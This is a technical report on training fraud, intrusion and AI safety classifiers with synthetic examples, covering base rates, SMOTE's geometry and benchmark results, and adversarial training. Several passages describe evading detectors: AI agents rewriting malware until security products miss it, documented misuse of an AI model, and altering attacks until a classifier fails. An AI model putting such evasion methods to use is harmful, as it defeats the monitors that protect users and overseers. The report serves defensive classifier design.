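# Training harm classifiers on synthetic examples when real attacks are rare

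## Why rare attacks are hard to learn from

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely an event, message or conversation is to be an attack or a harmful use. Banks run these models on card payments, companies run them on their network traffic, and AI developers run them on requests to chatbots and agents, where they are called safety classifiers. In all three settings, the builders have millions of harmless examples but very few real attacks, meaning examples produced by someone who was actually trying to do harm. So they also make artificial attacks, known as synthetic examples, and train on those too. Whether this helps depends on what the builders lack, because "rarity" can refer to two different shortages.

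### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A classifier learns from examples, each made up of features and a label, "attack" or "harmless". For a card payment, the features might be the amount, the hour, the country and the time since the last purchase. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights gradually so that the scores of labelled attacks go up and the scores of everything else go down. A neural network has many more weights and works out its own features from raw text, but it also learns to separate attacks from harmless cases mostly from the labels.

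The operator then picks a threshold and flags every case that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. Four quantities describe the result:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks.
- The base rate is the share of all cases in real use that are attacks.

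Recall looks only at attacks and the false-positive rate only at harmless cases, so neither depends on how common attacks are. Precision does, heavily. Take 1,000,000 conversations with 10 attacks among them, and a classifier with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

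Of the roughly 1,009 flagged conversations, 9 are attacks, so precision is 0.9% and a reviewer has to read about 112 flagged conversations for every attack. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f, precision is b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f). When b is tiny, false positives make up most of the denominator. Perfect recall would raise precision in the example only to 1%, whereas a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate would raise it to about 8%.

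Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits a network intrusion detector. The fallacy is the human habit of ignoring the base rate. A later version, Axelsson (2000), illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

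Test results can hide the problem because testers tend to use equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, tested a gambling-harm detector on a balanced set of 236 texts. The detector caught 85.6% of the harmful texts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so its precision was 100%. But with so few texts, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. A cautious lower bound on precision is then 20% if one text in a hundred is harmful, and about 0.02% if one in 100,000 is.

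### A small share and a small number

In the example above, attacks make up a small share of the conversations (one in 100,000), and there are only ten of them. Weiss calls these two separate problems relative and absolute rarity in *Mining with Rarity*, a 2004 survey. If attacks make up one per cent of a dataset, there are ten in a thousand conversations and a hundred thousand in ten million. Only the larger dataset could show what attacks look like.

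A small share of attacks causes trouble mainly because standard methods count every case equally. A classifier that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate on the million conversations. Weiss reports that practitioners often see zero recall on the rare class when the data are very lopsided. SAS's manual *Detecting Rare Cases* gives a hypothetical example with 100 frauds among 100,000 card payments. If the data are noisy, there may be no payment with a fraud probability of 0.5 or more, so a classifier with that threshold flags nothing. Several fixes need no new attacks. If the scores still rank the frauds near the top, the operator can lower the threshold to catch them. Builders can also give attacks more weight in training, or discard most of the harmless cases and correct the predicted probabilities afterwards.

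Having few attacks limits how accurately logistic regression can estimate a model's weights, even when the data set is large. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves this for data sets in which rare events grow in number but become an ever smaller share of all cases. Ordinarily, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the total number of cases. Here it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁, where n₁ is the number of rare events. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many attacks, and adding harmless cases will not substitute for them.

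Builders can discard most of the harmless cases without making the estimates less precise, at least asymptotically, as long as the ones they keep still far outnumber the attacks. If they keep only about as many harmless cases as attacks, the estimates get somewhat worse. Duplicating the attacks, a common way of "balancing" a data set, adds no new information, takes more computing time and can also make the estimates worse.

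If anything, the theorem understates the difficulty of harm detection, because it assumes that n₁ is large and that one fixed set of weights describes every attack. Ten attacks is a small sample, and real attacks come in families that share a method or a goal but may have little in common with other families. The discarded harmless cases are also useful in practice. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires thousands of them, and training on them exposes the classifier to the odd things that innocent people do.

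Broader surveys also suggest that imbalance does less damage when there are enough examples to learn from. According to *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022), even a very high imbalance does little damage if the two classes are well separated and the training set represents both sufficiently. *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (2015) cites experiments in which the damage from imbalance faded as the training set grew. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (2025) formally defines small sample size and imbalance as separate conditions, but it measures sample size by the total number of cases. That measure fits harm detection badly, since a bank with fifty million payments and thirty examples of a new fraud still has a small-sample problem.

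Synthetic examples that only restate the known attacks make up for the shortage of real ones no better than duplicates would. To help, they must add something the data doesn't contain, such as knowledge of how attackers work, or at least an assumption about attacks that happens to be true.

### How each field comes by its real attacks

In payment fraud, cardholders usually label the attacks by disputing charges. These labels arrive late, and a fraud that nobody notices stays in the records as a harmless payment. But customers have a reason to check their statements, so banks collect more examples of real attacks than anyone else discussed in this report.

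Victims of network intrusion don't receive a regular record, such as a monthly bank statement, that would reveal the attack. Investigators reconstruct attacks from logs after someone has discovered them, and researchers record what intruders do to decoy machines. Decoys mostly attract people who are scanning the whole internet, so they are a poor source of examples of a patient attacker with one target.

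Developers of AI systems see every conversation, but they have to find the attacks among them. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic uses versions of its Claude model as safety classifiers, which must process trillions of tokens (word fragments). Investigators also look for unusual spikes in account activity, compare their records with outside threat data and watch hacker forums. These methods find few attackers relative to the volume of text. Anthropic based an analysis of cyber misuse on 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Few outsiders can study such material, because user conversations are private and, as OpenAI notes, labs usually cannot share them. For anyone else, harmful examples are "scarce and ethically fraught to source", according to *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026).

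### What known misuse of an AI system looks like

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (covertly training another model on Claude's answers). The report includes nine influence operations, six weapons cases and five biology cases.

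The variety within that list matters more than its length. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news stories in fixed batches. A cell in northern Yemen had Claude write guidance software for rockets. An employee of a Moscow design bureau wanted help with price quotes and tender documents for goods that European export controls blocked. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. It advertised the service as fully human. As text, these have almost nothing in common. A classifier that had learned to recognise three of them would be unlikely to flag the fourth.

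Some cases contained little to recognise. Each procurement request from Moscow looked mundane on its own. The instructions behind the dating personas read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the money-making. A Kenyan operator who produced fake grassroots tweets in batches of fifty used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. More examples would not solve this, because the harmful and harmless texts are nearly the same, and the evidence that distinguishes them is in other messages, in the account's history or off the platform.

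The cases also show that the number of attacks depends on whether we count messages or methods. The dating personas alone produced about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, but the messages all used one method. A classifier trained on all 2.36 million would learn mostly about one studio's dating apps.

Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so their proportions are no guide to what a classifier will usually encounter. The collection also leaves out any operation that went undetected. Some cases surfaced because a classifier blocked a request, some through internal investigations, and some through outside tips (OpenAI supplied the one about Kenya). A classifier trained on the collection will therefore be best at catching the kinds of attacks that have already been detected.

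### Gaps in the training examples

Coverage is the extent to which the training examples include the kinds of attack that occur in real use. A blind spot is a kind of real attack that the classifier mostly misses because its training examples did not represent it. Weiss illustrates this with a diagram in which the rare class occupies five separate regions, one large and four small. The learner finds the large region, roughly outlines three of the small ones and misses the last completely. These errors barely lower overall recall if most test attacks come from the large region.

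Small regions are easily lost to significance tests and wrong labels. Some learning methods drop any pattern that could be a coincidence. By one such test, with equal numbers in both classes, a pattern must cover at least seven examples to be significant at the 99% level, because seven coin tosses all come up heads less than once in a hundred tries. Ten attacks spread evenly over five families make two each, so this test would drop them all. Wrong labels also do more harm in small regions. On Weiss's map, two mislabelled points wipe out a small region, while four in the large one change nothing. Frauds that nobody disputed and intrusions that nobody noticed are wrong labels of this kind.

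Blind spots are one result of distribution shift, any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it receives in use. Harmless cases can differ as well as attacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, built to catch people using the model for hacking. Of the 52,387 conversations used to train it, 27,994 came from deployment, 17,212 from an automated system that plays the attacker, and the rest from vendors. About 46% contained something harmful, a higher share than any real service would receive.

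Alfano and colleagues set the probe's alarm thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. With the same thresholds, it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. It caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their own test set, but 78.7% of 1,000 isolated harmful requests from an outside benchmark. Neither the false-positive rate nor the recall carried over from one dataset to another. The probe also found deployment conversations harder to classify than synthetic ones, so testing it only on synthetic conversations would have overstated its performance.

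Concept drift is change over time in what attacks or harmless cases look like. Some drift is innocent, as when people take up new tools and last year's sample of normal use becomes outdated. But attackers also change their methods to evade the detector. In Anthropic's September collection, one espionage group that the company links to Russia had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents rewrote the malware and tried again until nothing detected it.

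### Four ways to make more attacks

Builders who want better coverage than their real attacks provide have four main options, which differ in where the extra knowledge comes from.

- **Interpolation** places new examples between known attacks that resemble each other, as the widely used method SMOTE does, on the assumption that whatever lies between two attacks is also an attack.
- **Alteration** changes a known attack so that it looks different and still works, which takes knowledge of what an attacker can change without spoiling the attack.
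- **Simulation** has testers or automated tools carry out attacks in a test environment and records the traces, so the knowledge is that of the testers and the toolmakers.
- **Generation by a language model** draws on whatever the model has absorbed about attacks, often under the direction of a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content, as in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

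Generating enough synthetic examples is rarely the problem. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) used a model to invent ten user personas and 200 scenarios from a constitution, enough for up to 60,000 dialogues. But every generation method leaves its own artifacts in the text, and a classifier can learn those instead of the attack. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, which produces harmful text by pushing on a language model's internal activations, reports that the texts drift in length and their variety collapses. A classifier that learns such artifacts may do well on held-out synthetic examples and fail on real ones, so the paper calls for testing it on an independent collection of real harmful content before deployment.

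## Interpolating between known attacks with SMOTE

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, makes new attacks by placing points between known ones. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) proposed the method for tables of numbers, such as payment records. By November 2026, more than 34,000 works had cited that paper, according to the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026). SMOTE takes a few lines of code, works with any classifier and requires no knowledge of attackers. It assumes that whatever lies between two similar attacks is also an attack, which is sometimes true.

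### How the algorithm works

Each case is a list of numbers, one per feature, and so a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are features. To make one synthetic attack:

1. Pick a known attack x.
2. Find the k known attacks nearest to x in straight-line distance. The usual choice is k = 5.
3. Pick one of these neighbours at random and call it x′.
4. Draw a random number w between 0 and 1.
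5. Create the point z = x + w(x′ − x) and label it an attack.

Say the two features are the amount of a payment in hundreds of dollars and the hour of the day. A known fraud at x = (2, 4) is then a payment of $200 at 4 a.m., and its neighbour x′ = (6, 6) is a payment of $600 at 6 a.m. The difference x′ − x is (4, 2). With w = 0.25, the synthetic fraud is (2, 4) + 0.25 × (4, 2) = (3, 4.5), a payment of $300 at half past four. Other values of w give other points on the same line. (Read literally, the pseudo-code in the original paper draws a new w for every feature, which would scatter the points over a rectangle. The paper's text and worked example use a single w, as do later definitions.)

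Builders repeat this until they have as many synthetic attacks as they want. Chawla and colleagues gave the amount as a percentage, where 200% means two synthetic examples for each real one. They also discarded some of the common cases.

SMOTE was designed to improve on plain duplication. When the training data contains many copies of one attack, a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, can learn a rule so narrow that it misses a new attack that differs slightly. Adding synthetic points between the known attacks makes the tree learn broader rules. On a mammogram dataset with 260 calcifications among 11,183 samples, trees trained with heavy duplication grew much bigger than trees trained with SMOTE and recognised fewer of the calcifications.

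Interpolation makes sense for quantities but not for categories such as network protocol or country, since no country is halfway between Kenya and Norway. An extension called SMOTE-NC gives such features the most common value among the neighbours. Interpolation can also fail for numbers that wrap around, such as times of day. The formula puts the midpoint between a fraud at 23:00 and one at 01:00 at noon instead of midnight. Distance also depends on units, so if amounts are in cents and times are in hours, the amount largely determines which attacks count as neighbours unless the builders rescale the features first.

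Harmless cases play no part in any of the five steps. Nothing stops z from landing in the middle of them.

### Points between two attack families

Suppose a bank knows of three account takeovers and twenty purchases with stolen cards, and the two kinds of fraud look very different. If SMOTE uses k = 5 nearest neighbours, each takeover has only two other takeovers to draw on, so its other three neighbours must be stolen-card purchases. Three in five of the synthetic points that start from a takeover therefore lie on a line between the two kinds of fraud, where there may be no real fraud.

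If the bank makes 1,000 synthetic frauds and starts equally often from each known one, about 870 will start from a stolen-card purchase and 130 from a takeover. Of those 130, about 52 will stay within the takeover family and 78 will fall in the gap between the two families. So the bank gets more points in the gap than new examples of takeovers, the family that had too few. The 78 points do little harm if the gap is empty, but if ordinary customers are in it, the classifier learns to flag them.

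SMOTE interpolates between unrelated attacks more often as attacks get scarcer. If ten attacks are spread evenly over five distant families, as in the example of Weiss's significance test, only one of each attack's five nearest neighbours comes from its own family. Four in five synthetic points then fall between unrelated families.

A smaller k helps if the builders know the size of each family. With k = 2, each of the three takeovers has only the other two as neighbours, though all the new points lie on the sides of one triangle. Builders can also run SMOTE separately within each family. Neither method works for a family with a single known case, because all its neighbours belong to other families. With five or fewer attacks in total, standard implementations with k = 5 stop with an error.

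Chawla and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in a data set from a simulation of a can being crushed, where they wanted to find the region of interest. The features described the physics at each point of the can but not the point's location, so a synthetic point made from two similar points could fall beneath the surface, where nothing of interest happens. They used less SMOTE on this data set than on their others.

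It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary data. Intharah and colleagues describe work by Hassanat and co-authors, who hid some of the common cases, ran SMOTE on the rest and found that synthetic points were often closer to a hidden common case than to a rare one. That would be a serious defect, but the evidence comes from one group. Only 6 of the 71 empirical studies in the review examine the synthetic data directly, while the others only measure how well a classifier performs after training on it.

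### What the geometry rules out

Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026) prove in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* that SMOTE's synthetic points always fall within the convex hull of the known attacks. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. SMOTE's points stay inside it because each one lies on a line between two known attacks. In the paper's notation, Supp(Z) ⊆ Conv(X), where Supp(Z) is the region in which synthetic points can occur and X is the region in which the rare class occurs. The synthetic points do not fill the whole hull. If the attacks sit in three clusters at the corners of a triangle, the synthetic points can lie along the edges but not in the middle.

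The same limit applies to every weighted sum of features, including the one inside logistic regression. For any list of weights a,

a·z = (1 − w)(a·x) + w(a·x′),

which is an average of the values for the two parents. No synthetic attack can therefore be more extreme than the most extreme known attack, on any single feature or on any weighted combination of them. If no known fraud exceeds $900, no synthetic one does. If a feature is zero in all known attacks, because attackers have not yet used the tool that it records, then it is also zero in all the synthetic ones. A thousand more zeros are no evidence that attackers will keep avoiding the tool, but training counts them as if they were.

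A second result says that the synthetic points crowd around the originals when k/n is small, where n is the number of known attacks. The reason is that with 50,000 attacks, the five nearest to any one of them are usually very close. Let R be the radius of a ball that contains the rare class and d the number of features, with d at least 2. Then for any γ between 0 and 1/d,

P(‖z − x‖ > 12R(k/n)^γ) ≤ (k/n)^(2/d − 2γ).

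The typical distance from z to its starting point is therefore on the order of R(k/n)^(1/d). With k = 5 and two features, the factor multiplying R is 0.1 for 500 attacks and 0.01 for 50,000. Sakho and colleagues show that, in the limit of many attacks, default SMOTE reproduces the distribution of the known attacks by making near-copies of them.

With ten attacks, the factor is 0.7 for two features and 0.98 for thirty. Real features overlap in what they measure, so the effective number of dimensions is usually smaller. The copying result therefore matters little to someone with a handful of attacks. Their synthetic points will be new because the neighbours are far apart, which is also when the assumption about the space between them is least safe. With a large collection, the assumption is fairly safe, but the points add little.

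The last result concerns the edge. Suppose that the rare class fills a ball of radius R fairly evenly, and let z be a point within a distance ε of the surface. With more than one feature, and for small enough ε, the density of synthetic points at z satisfies

f(z) ≤ C · ((n − 1)/k) · (ε/R)^(1/4),

where C depends on the number of features and on how dense the real attacks can get. As ε shrinks to zero, so does the bound, even though real attacks are about as common at the edge as anywhere else. The reason is simple enough. A point near the surface can only lie on a line that has at least one end just as near to the surface, and few known attacks are that far out. For k = 5 and a large n the depleted strip is very thin. Raising k makes the synthetic points more varied but widens the strip, so builders cannot cure both problems by changing k.

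SMOTE therefore can't be relied on to cover attack families that nobody has seen. If a new family lies outside the convex hull of the known ones, SMOTE cannot produce an example of it. If it lies inside, a line between two known families might pass through it, but only by chance, just as other synthetic attacks land among harmless cases by chance. A classifier may still catch the new family, because the rule it learns extends beyond its training examples. For example, a classifier that has learned that large payments are suspicious will flag even larger ones. But this would be due to the features and the real attacks, and SMOTE would have added no coverage.

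The geometry also makes the synthetic data less private than they look. Intharah and colleagues describe two methods from Ganev and co-authors for recovering real records from SMOTE's output. When three records lie on one line, the middle one must be synthetic, which lets an attacker separate real from synthetic records in a mixed data set. In a purely synthetic data set, the real records are the points where several such lines meet. Finding these points recovered 85% of the real rare records on average, with no false ones. A bank that shares synthetic fraud records made with SMOTE may therefore expose its customers' real records.

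### Variants that choose where to put the points

Borderline-SMOTE focuses on attacks that are close to harmless cases, because the classifier's decision boundary has to separate the two. For each known attack, it counts the harmless cases among the m nearest examples of either kind. It generates new points only from attacks for which this count is at least m/2 but less than m. It excludes attacks whose m nearest neighbours are all harmless, on the assumption that they are probably noise. In harm detection, such an attack might equally be the first known case of a family that closely resembles normal traffic.

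ADASYN (adaptive synthetic sampling) generates synthetic points from every attack that has harmless neighbours, and generates more for attacks with more such neighbours. An attack surrounded by harmless cases therefore gets the most synthetic points. This helps the classifier if the attack is real, but harms it if the "attack" is a legitimate payment that a customer disputed by mistake.

Sakho and colleagues designed Multivariate Gaussian SMOTE to avoid the limitations they had proved for SMOTE. It takes an attack and its d + 1 nearest neighbours, computes their average and their spread in each direction, and draws new points from a bell-shaped distribution with that centre and spread. Some of these points fall outside the convex hull, but not far.

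SMOTE has dozens more variants. Intharah and colleagues analysed 36 and found that those published since 2018 change, on average, between three and four of SMOTE's design choices at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused any improvement. In the papers that propose them, new methods beat plain SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner, and 68 of 69 such papers rate their own method as the best overall. Intharah and colleagues then tested ten other oversampling methods, including plain duplication, on 110 data sets with two strong classifiers, and found that none helped the classifiers rank the rare cases better than SMOTE did.

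### Experiments with weak and strong classifiers

Most experiments measure how well the scores rank the cases, usually with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a random rare case scores higher than a random common one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

Chawla and colleagues tested SMOTE on nine data sets with the C4.5 decision tree, the Ripper rule learner, and naive Bayes. They report AUCs for the decision tree on eight of the data sets. On all eight, combining SMOTE with discarding common cases gave a higher AUC than discarding alone, but only by 0.001 to 0.008, and only with the best of up to six amounts of SMOTE. On the data set with the fewest rare cases, 41 oil slicks in satellite images, four of the five amounts did worse than no SMOTE. They also compared SMOTE with moving the tree's threshold on one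 data set, and SMOTE did better throughout.

Twenty years later, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, repeated the test on 73 data sets with seven classifiers, including XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM, which build hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They split each data set into 60% for training, 20% for choosing the settings and 20% for testing, and ran everything seven times. The table shows results for five of the classifiers. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which depends on the classification threshold.

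| Classifier | AUC, no SMOTE | AUC, SMOTE | F1 at threshold 0.5, no SMOTE | F1 at threshold 0.5, SMOTE | F1 with tuned threshold, no SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.673 | 0.804 | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Decision tree | 0.790 | 0.808 | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| LightGBM | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 0.504 |
| XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

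SMOTE improved the ranking a lot for the neural network, somewhat for the decision tree and LightGBM, and not detectably for XGBoost or CatBoost. CatBoost without SMOTE had a higher AUC than any of the weaker classifiers with it. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, SMOTE seems to improve CatBoost's F1 enormously, which explains why so many people believe in the method, but moving the threshold gives the same gain with no synthetic data. Simply duplicating the rare examples gives nearly the same F1 (0.525).

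Elor and Averbuch-Elor can also explain the older results. When they chose SMOTE's settings by looking at the test data, as many earlier studies had, SMOTE beat the baseline for every classifier, including the strong ones. When they chose the settings using separate data, the advantage disappeared for the strong classifiers.

### What happens when rare cases are very few

Data sets in which a tenth of the cases are rare say little about fraud. Sakho and colleagues started with 13 data sets and a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. On 11 of the 13, doing nothing about the imbalance was best. They then deleted rare cases at random to push their share down to 20%, 10% or 1%. Even then doing nothing usually held up, but there were six data sets,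 original or thinned out, on which something else beat it. Three of the six are worth setting side by side:

| Method | Card fraud (0.2% rare) | Speech sounds (1% rare) | California housing (1% rare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.776 | 0.198 | 0.298 |
| Class weights | 0.783 | 0.211 | 0.283 |
| Duplication | 0.787 | 0.200 | 0.277 |
| SMOTE | 0.773 | 0.224 | 0.242 |
| Gaussian SMOTE | 0.747 | 0.269 | 0.322 |

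Gaussian SMOTE was best on four of the six data sets. On the speech data, where the deletions left only about 40 rare cases, it raised the PR AUC by more than a third. So it can improve even a strong classifier when examples are very few. But on the card-fraud data, the only set of the six that involves an attack, both Gaussian and plain SMOTE did worse than leaving the data unchanged, and duplication was best by a small margin. That data set has several hundred frauds, which may be enough to train a random forest without oversampling.

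Deleting cases at random is also an imperfect model of rare attacks. It leaves a small but fair sample of the rare class, and the test cases come from that same class, whereas a bank's thirty known examples of a new fraud include only the frauds that somebody noticed. None of these experiments tests whether SMOTE helps detect a whole family of attacks that was left out of training.

### Data with many features

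Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, studied what happens when there are far more features than samples, as in gene-expression data. With so many features, even the nearest neighbour of a point is almost as unrelated to it as any other point, so they treat x and x′ as independent draws with the same average and the same variance σ². The synthetic point is z = (1 − w)x + wx′. Its average is the same as that of the real cases, but for a given w its variance is ((1 − w)² + w²)σ². Averaged over all w between 0 and 1, each of the two squares comes to 1/3, so

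Var(z) = (2/3)σ².

The synthetic cases are thus bunched more closely around the middle than the real ones. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the most common label among the training cases closest to it, so this bunching biases it towards the attack label. If the two classes hardly differ, the average squared distance on each feature is σ² + σ² = 2σ² between a new case and a real training case, but σ² + (2/3)σ² = (5/3)σ² between a new case and a synthetic one. Chance variation hides this difference when there are only a few features, but over hundreds of features the difference adds up until the nearest neighbour of almost any new case is synthetic, and the classifier labels nearly everything an attack. In a simulation with 80 samples and no difference between the classes, this happened by about 300 features.

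Discarding features before applying SMOTE fixed the problem, and k-nearest-neighbour classifiers then benefited from SMOTE. For most other classifiers, with 1,000 features, SMOTE made almost no difference. Randomly discarding common cases worked better, as did moving the threshold for several classifiers. Intharah and colleagues found much the same on five data sets with at least 100 features each, where SMOTE improved the PR AUC in only 9 of 30 combinations of data set and classifier.

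### Where the evidence stands after 25 years

The review by Intharah and colleagues includes a large benchmark comparing SMOTE with leaving the data unchanged, across 106 data sets and six classifiers (636 combinations). The results depended heavily on the measure used. SMOTE gave better results in 83.5% of combinations when measured by G-mean, 49.7% by AUC and 34.3% by PR AUC.

The G-mean is the square root of recall times (1 − false-positive rate), so it doesn't account for how rare attacks are. In the earlier example of a million conversations with ten attacks, suppose a classifier catches five attacks and flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. Its G-mean is 0.71, and a reviewer reads about 200 flagged conversations for every attack caught. If the classifier's scores rise so that it catches nine attacks but flags 5% of the harmless conversations, its G-mean rises to 0.92, but the reviewer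 reads more than 5,000 conversations per attack. Training on balanced data raises scores in this way. That helps only if reviewers can handle the extra false alarms, in which case the threshold could have been lowered instead. In the benchmark, a tuned threshold without SMOTE beat SMOTE on the G-mean by about 0.04 with both strong classifiers.

Some of the independent evidence is more encouraging. Kovács compared 85 methods on 104 data sets in 2019, the largest comparison in the review, and found that SMOTE raised the average AUC for all four classifiers tested, from 0.812 to 0.881 for the decision tree. But the four did not include a strong ensemble of trees, and Kovács did not compare SMOTE with a tuned threshold. The result therefore agrees with Elor and Averbuch-Elor's findings for weak classifiers.

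SMOTE seems to help even less when the classifier is better. Intharah and colleagues also tried TabPFN-3.5, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Without SMOTE, it ranked cases better than the random forest and the boosted trees. Adding SMOTE lowered its median AUC by 0.017 and its median PR AUC by 0.032.

There is little evidence on SMOTE for fraud and intrusion detection. The review draws no separate conclusions about either, although people use SMOTE for both. In a random sample of 289 applications, 27 were in finance and 22 in security. Cluster-SMOTE, an early variant, was tested on network intrusions. It restricts neighbours to the same cluster, which should prevent synthetic points between attack families. But that test merged all the attack types into one class, and in the review's own tests on general data, Cluster-SMOTE did no better than plain SMOTE.

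The many published applications don't settle the matter either. Of the 110 that Intharah and colleagues could read in full, only 9 compared SMOTE with class weights or a tuned threshold, and 46 made the synthetic examples before setting aside the test data, which inflates the results. *Data Balancing Strategies* (Yousefimehr, Ghatee and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers generative models as well as SMOTE, concludes that the best method depends on the data, the classifier and the performance measure.

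### Interpolating between texts

Safety classifiers work on text, so the first difficulty is defining a point "between" two messages. An old way to turn a message into numbers is to count its words. If one phishing message contains "invoice" once and another contains "password" twice, the point halfway between them has half an "invoice" and one "password", which no message can have.

Modern systems use embeddings, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. SMOTE can interpolate between embeddings, and a classifier that takes embeddings as input can train on the results. But a point between two embeddings may not be the embedding of any sentence. People can't read such a point to check whether it is harmful or send it to a chatbot to see what happens.

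Interpolation can also make synthetic attacks easy to distinguish from real texts. Many embedding models scale every text's vector to length 1. The midpoint of two such vectors has length √((1 + c)/2), where c is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. For c = 0.5, the midpoint has length 0.87. Because all real texts then have length 1 and all synthetic attacks are shorter, a flexible classifier could separate them by length alone and learn nothing about attacks. Rescaling the midpoint to length 1 removes that clue but still doesn't produce a sentence. Blagus and Lusa's arithmetic is another reason for caution, because embeddings have as many features as the data they studied.

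The gap between attack families is no easier to interpret. Requests for a phishing email and for ransomware are both harmful, but the embedding space between them could well include an office worker's question about suspicious attachments.

Some methods interpolate more carefully. DeepSMOTE trains one network to compress examples into short codes and another to turn codes back into examples, so that it can interpolate between codes and decode the result. Mixup blends any two examples, harmful or not, and blends their labels in the same proportion. A point three quarters of the way from a harmless example to an attack therefore gets the label 0.75 instead of being labelled an attack outright. Mixup can also work on a network's hidden layers, so it could be an option for probes, which read those layers. But Intharah and colleagues found less independent evidence on these methods than on methods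 for tabular data, and they limit their conclusions to tabular data.

### SMOTE, class weights or nothing

For a table of payments or connections, the sensible starting point is the strongest available classifier, trained only on the real data, with a threshold chosen on real cases held out from training. Another method is worth using only if it beats this baseline. Both Elor and Averbuch-Elor and the 2026 review give roughly this advice. It matters more when someone will use the scores as probabilities, because a classifier trained on balanced data rates attacks as far more likely than they are.

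Class weights, which make each attack count for more during training, are the next thing to try. The usual setting gives the two classes equal total weight, so in the million conversations each of the ten attacks would weigh as much as 99,999 harmless ones. This takes one line of code and adds no synthetic points where nobody has seen an attack. In the 2026 benchmark, weights did as well as SMOTE with both strong classifiers. They are most useful when the threshold has to stay at 0.5, perhaps because an old system doesn't allow any other value. Plain duplication of the attacks serves the same purpose. The danger is a wrong label. If one of the ten "attacks" is actually harmless, it carries a tenth of the attack class's total weight. Milder weights reduce that risk.

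SMOTE is worth trying when the builders must use a weak classifier, such as a small decision tree running inside a network device, or when they have a few dozen rare cases and a strong classifier performs poorly. The features should be quantities, and few enough that a case's nearest neighbours are actually similar to it. Each family should have clearly more than k known cases, and the builders should run SMOTE separately within each family. When a strong classifier performs poorly with a few dozen rare cases, the Gaussian variant has a better record than SMOTE, except on card fraud. A fair test compares either method against class weights and a tuned threshold, on real attacks that weren't used to make the synthetic ones.

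None of the three methods helps much with a family that has only one or two known cases. Weights and thresholds can make the classifier more sensitive to attacks like those, and SMOTE will mostly interpolate between them and attacks from other families. It makes more sense to work out which details of each known case an attacker could have changed.

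## Generating evasive variants of known attacks

When a bank refuses a stolen card or antivirus software quarantines a program, the attacker can change something and try again. Builders can anticipate these changes through adversarial training, in which they alter known attacks, keep the variants that the classifier misses and train on those. This can start from a single known attack, so it is an option for attack families too small for SMOTE. But it only works as intended if the builders know which changes leave the attack working.

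### The training loop

One round has four steps:

1. Take known attacks that the current classifier flags.
2. Alter each one until the classifier misses it. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong.
3. Add the altered attacks to the training data, still labelled as attacks.
4. Retrain, then go back to step 1, because the new classifier has different weak points.

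*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this as an optimisation problem with one maximisation nested inside a minimisation:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

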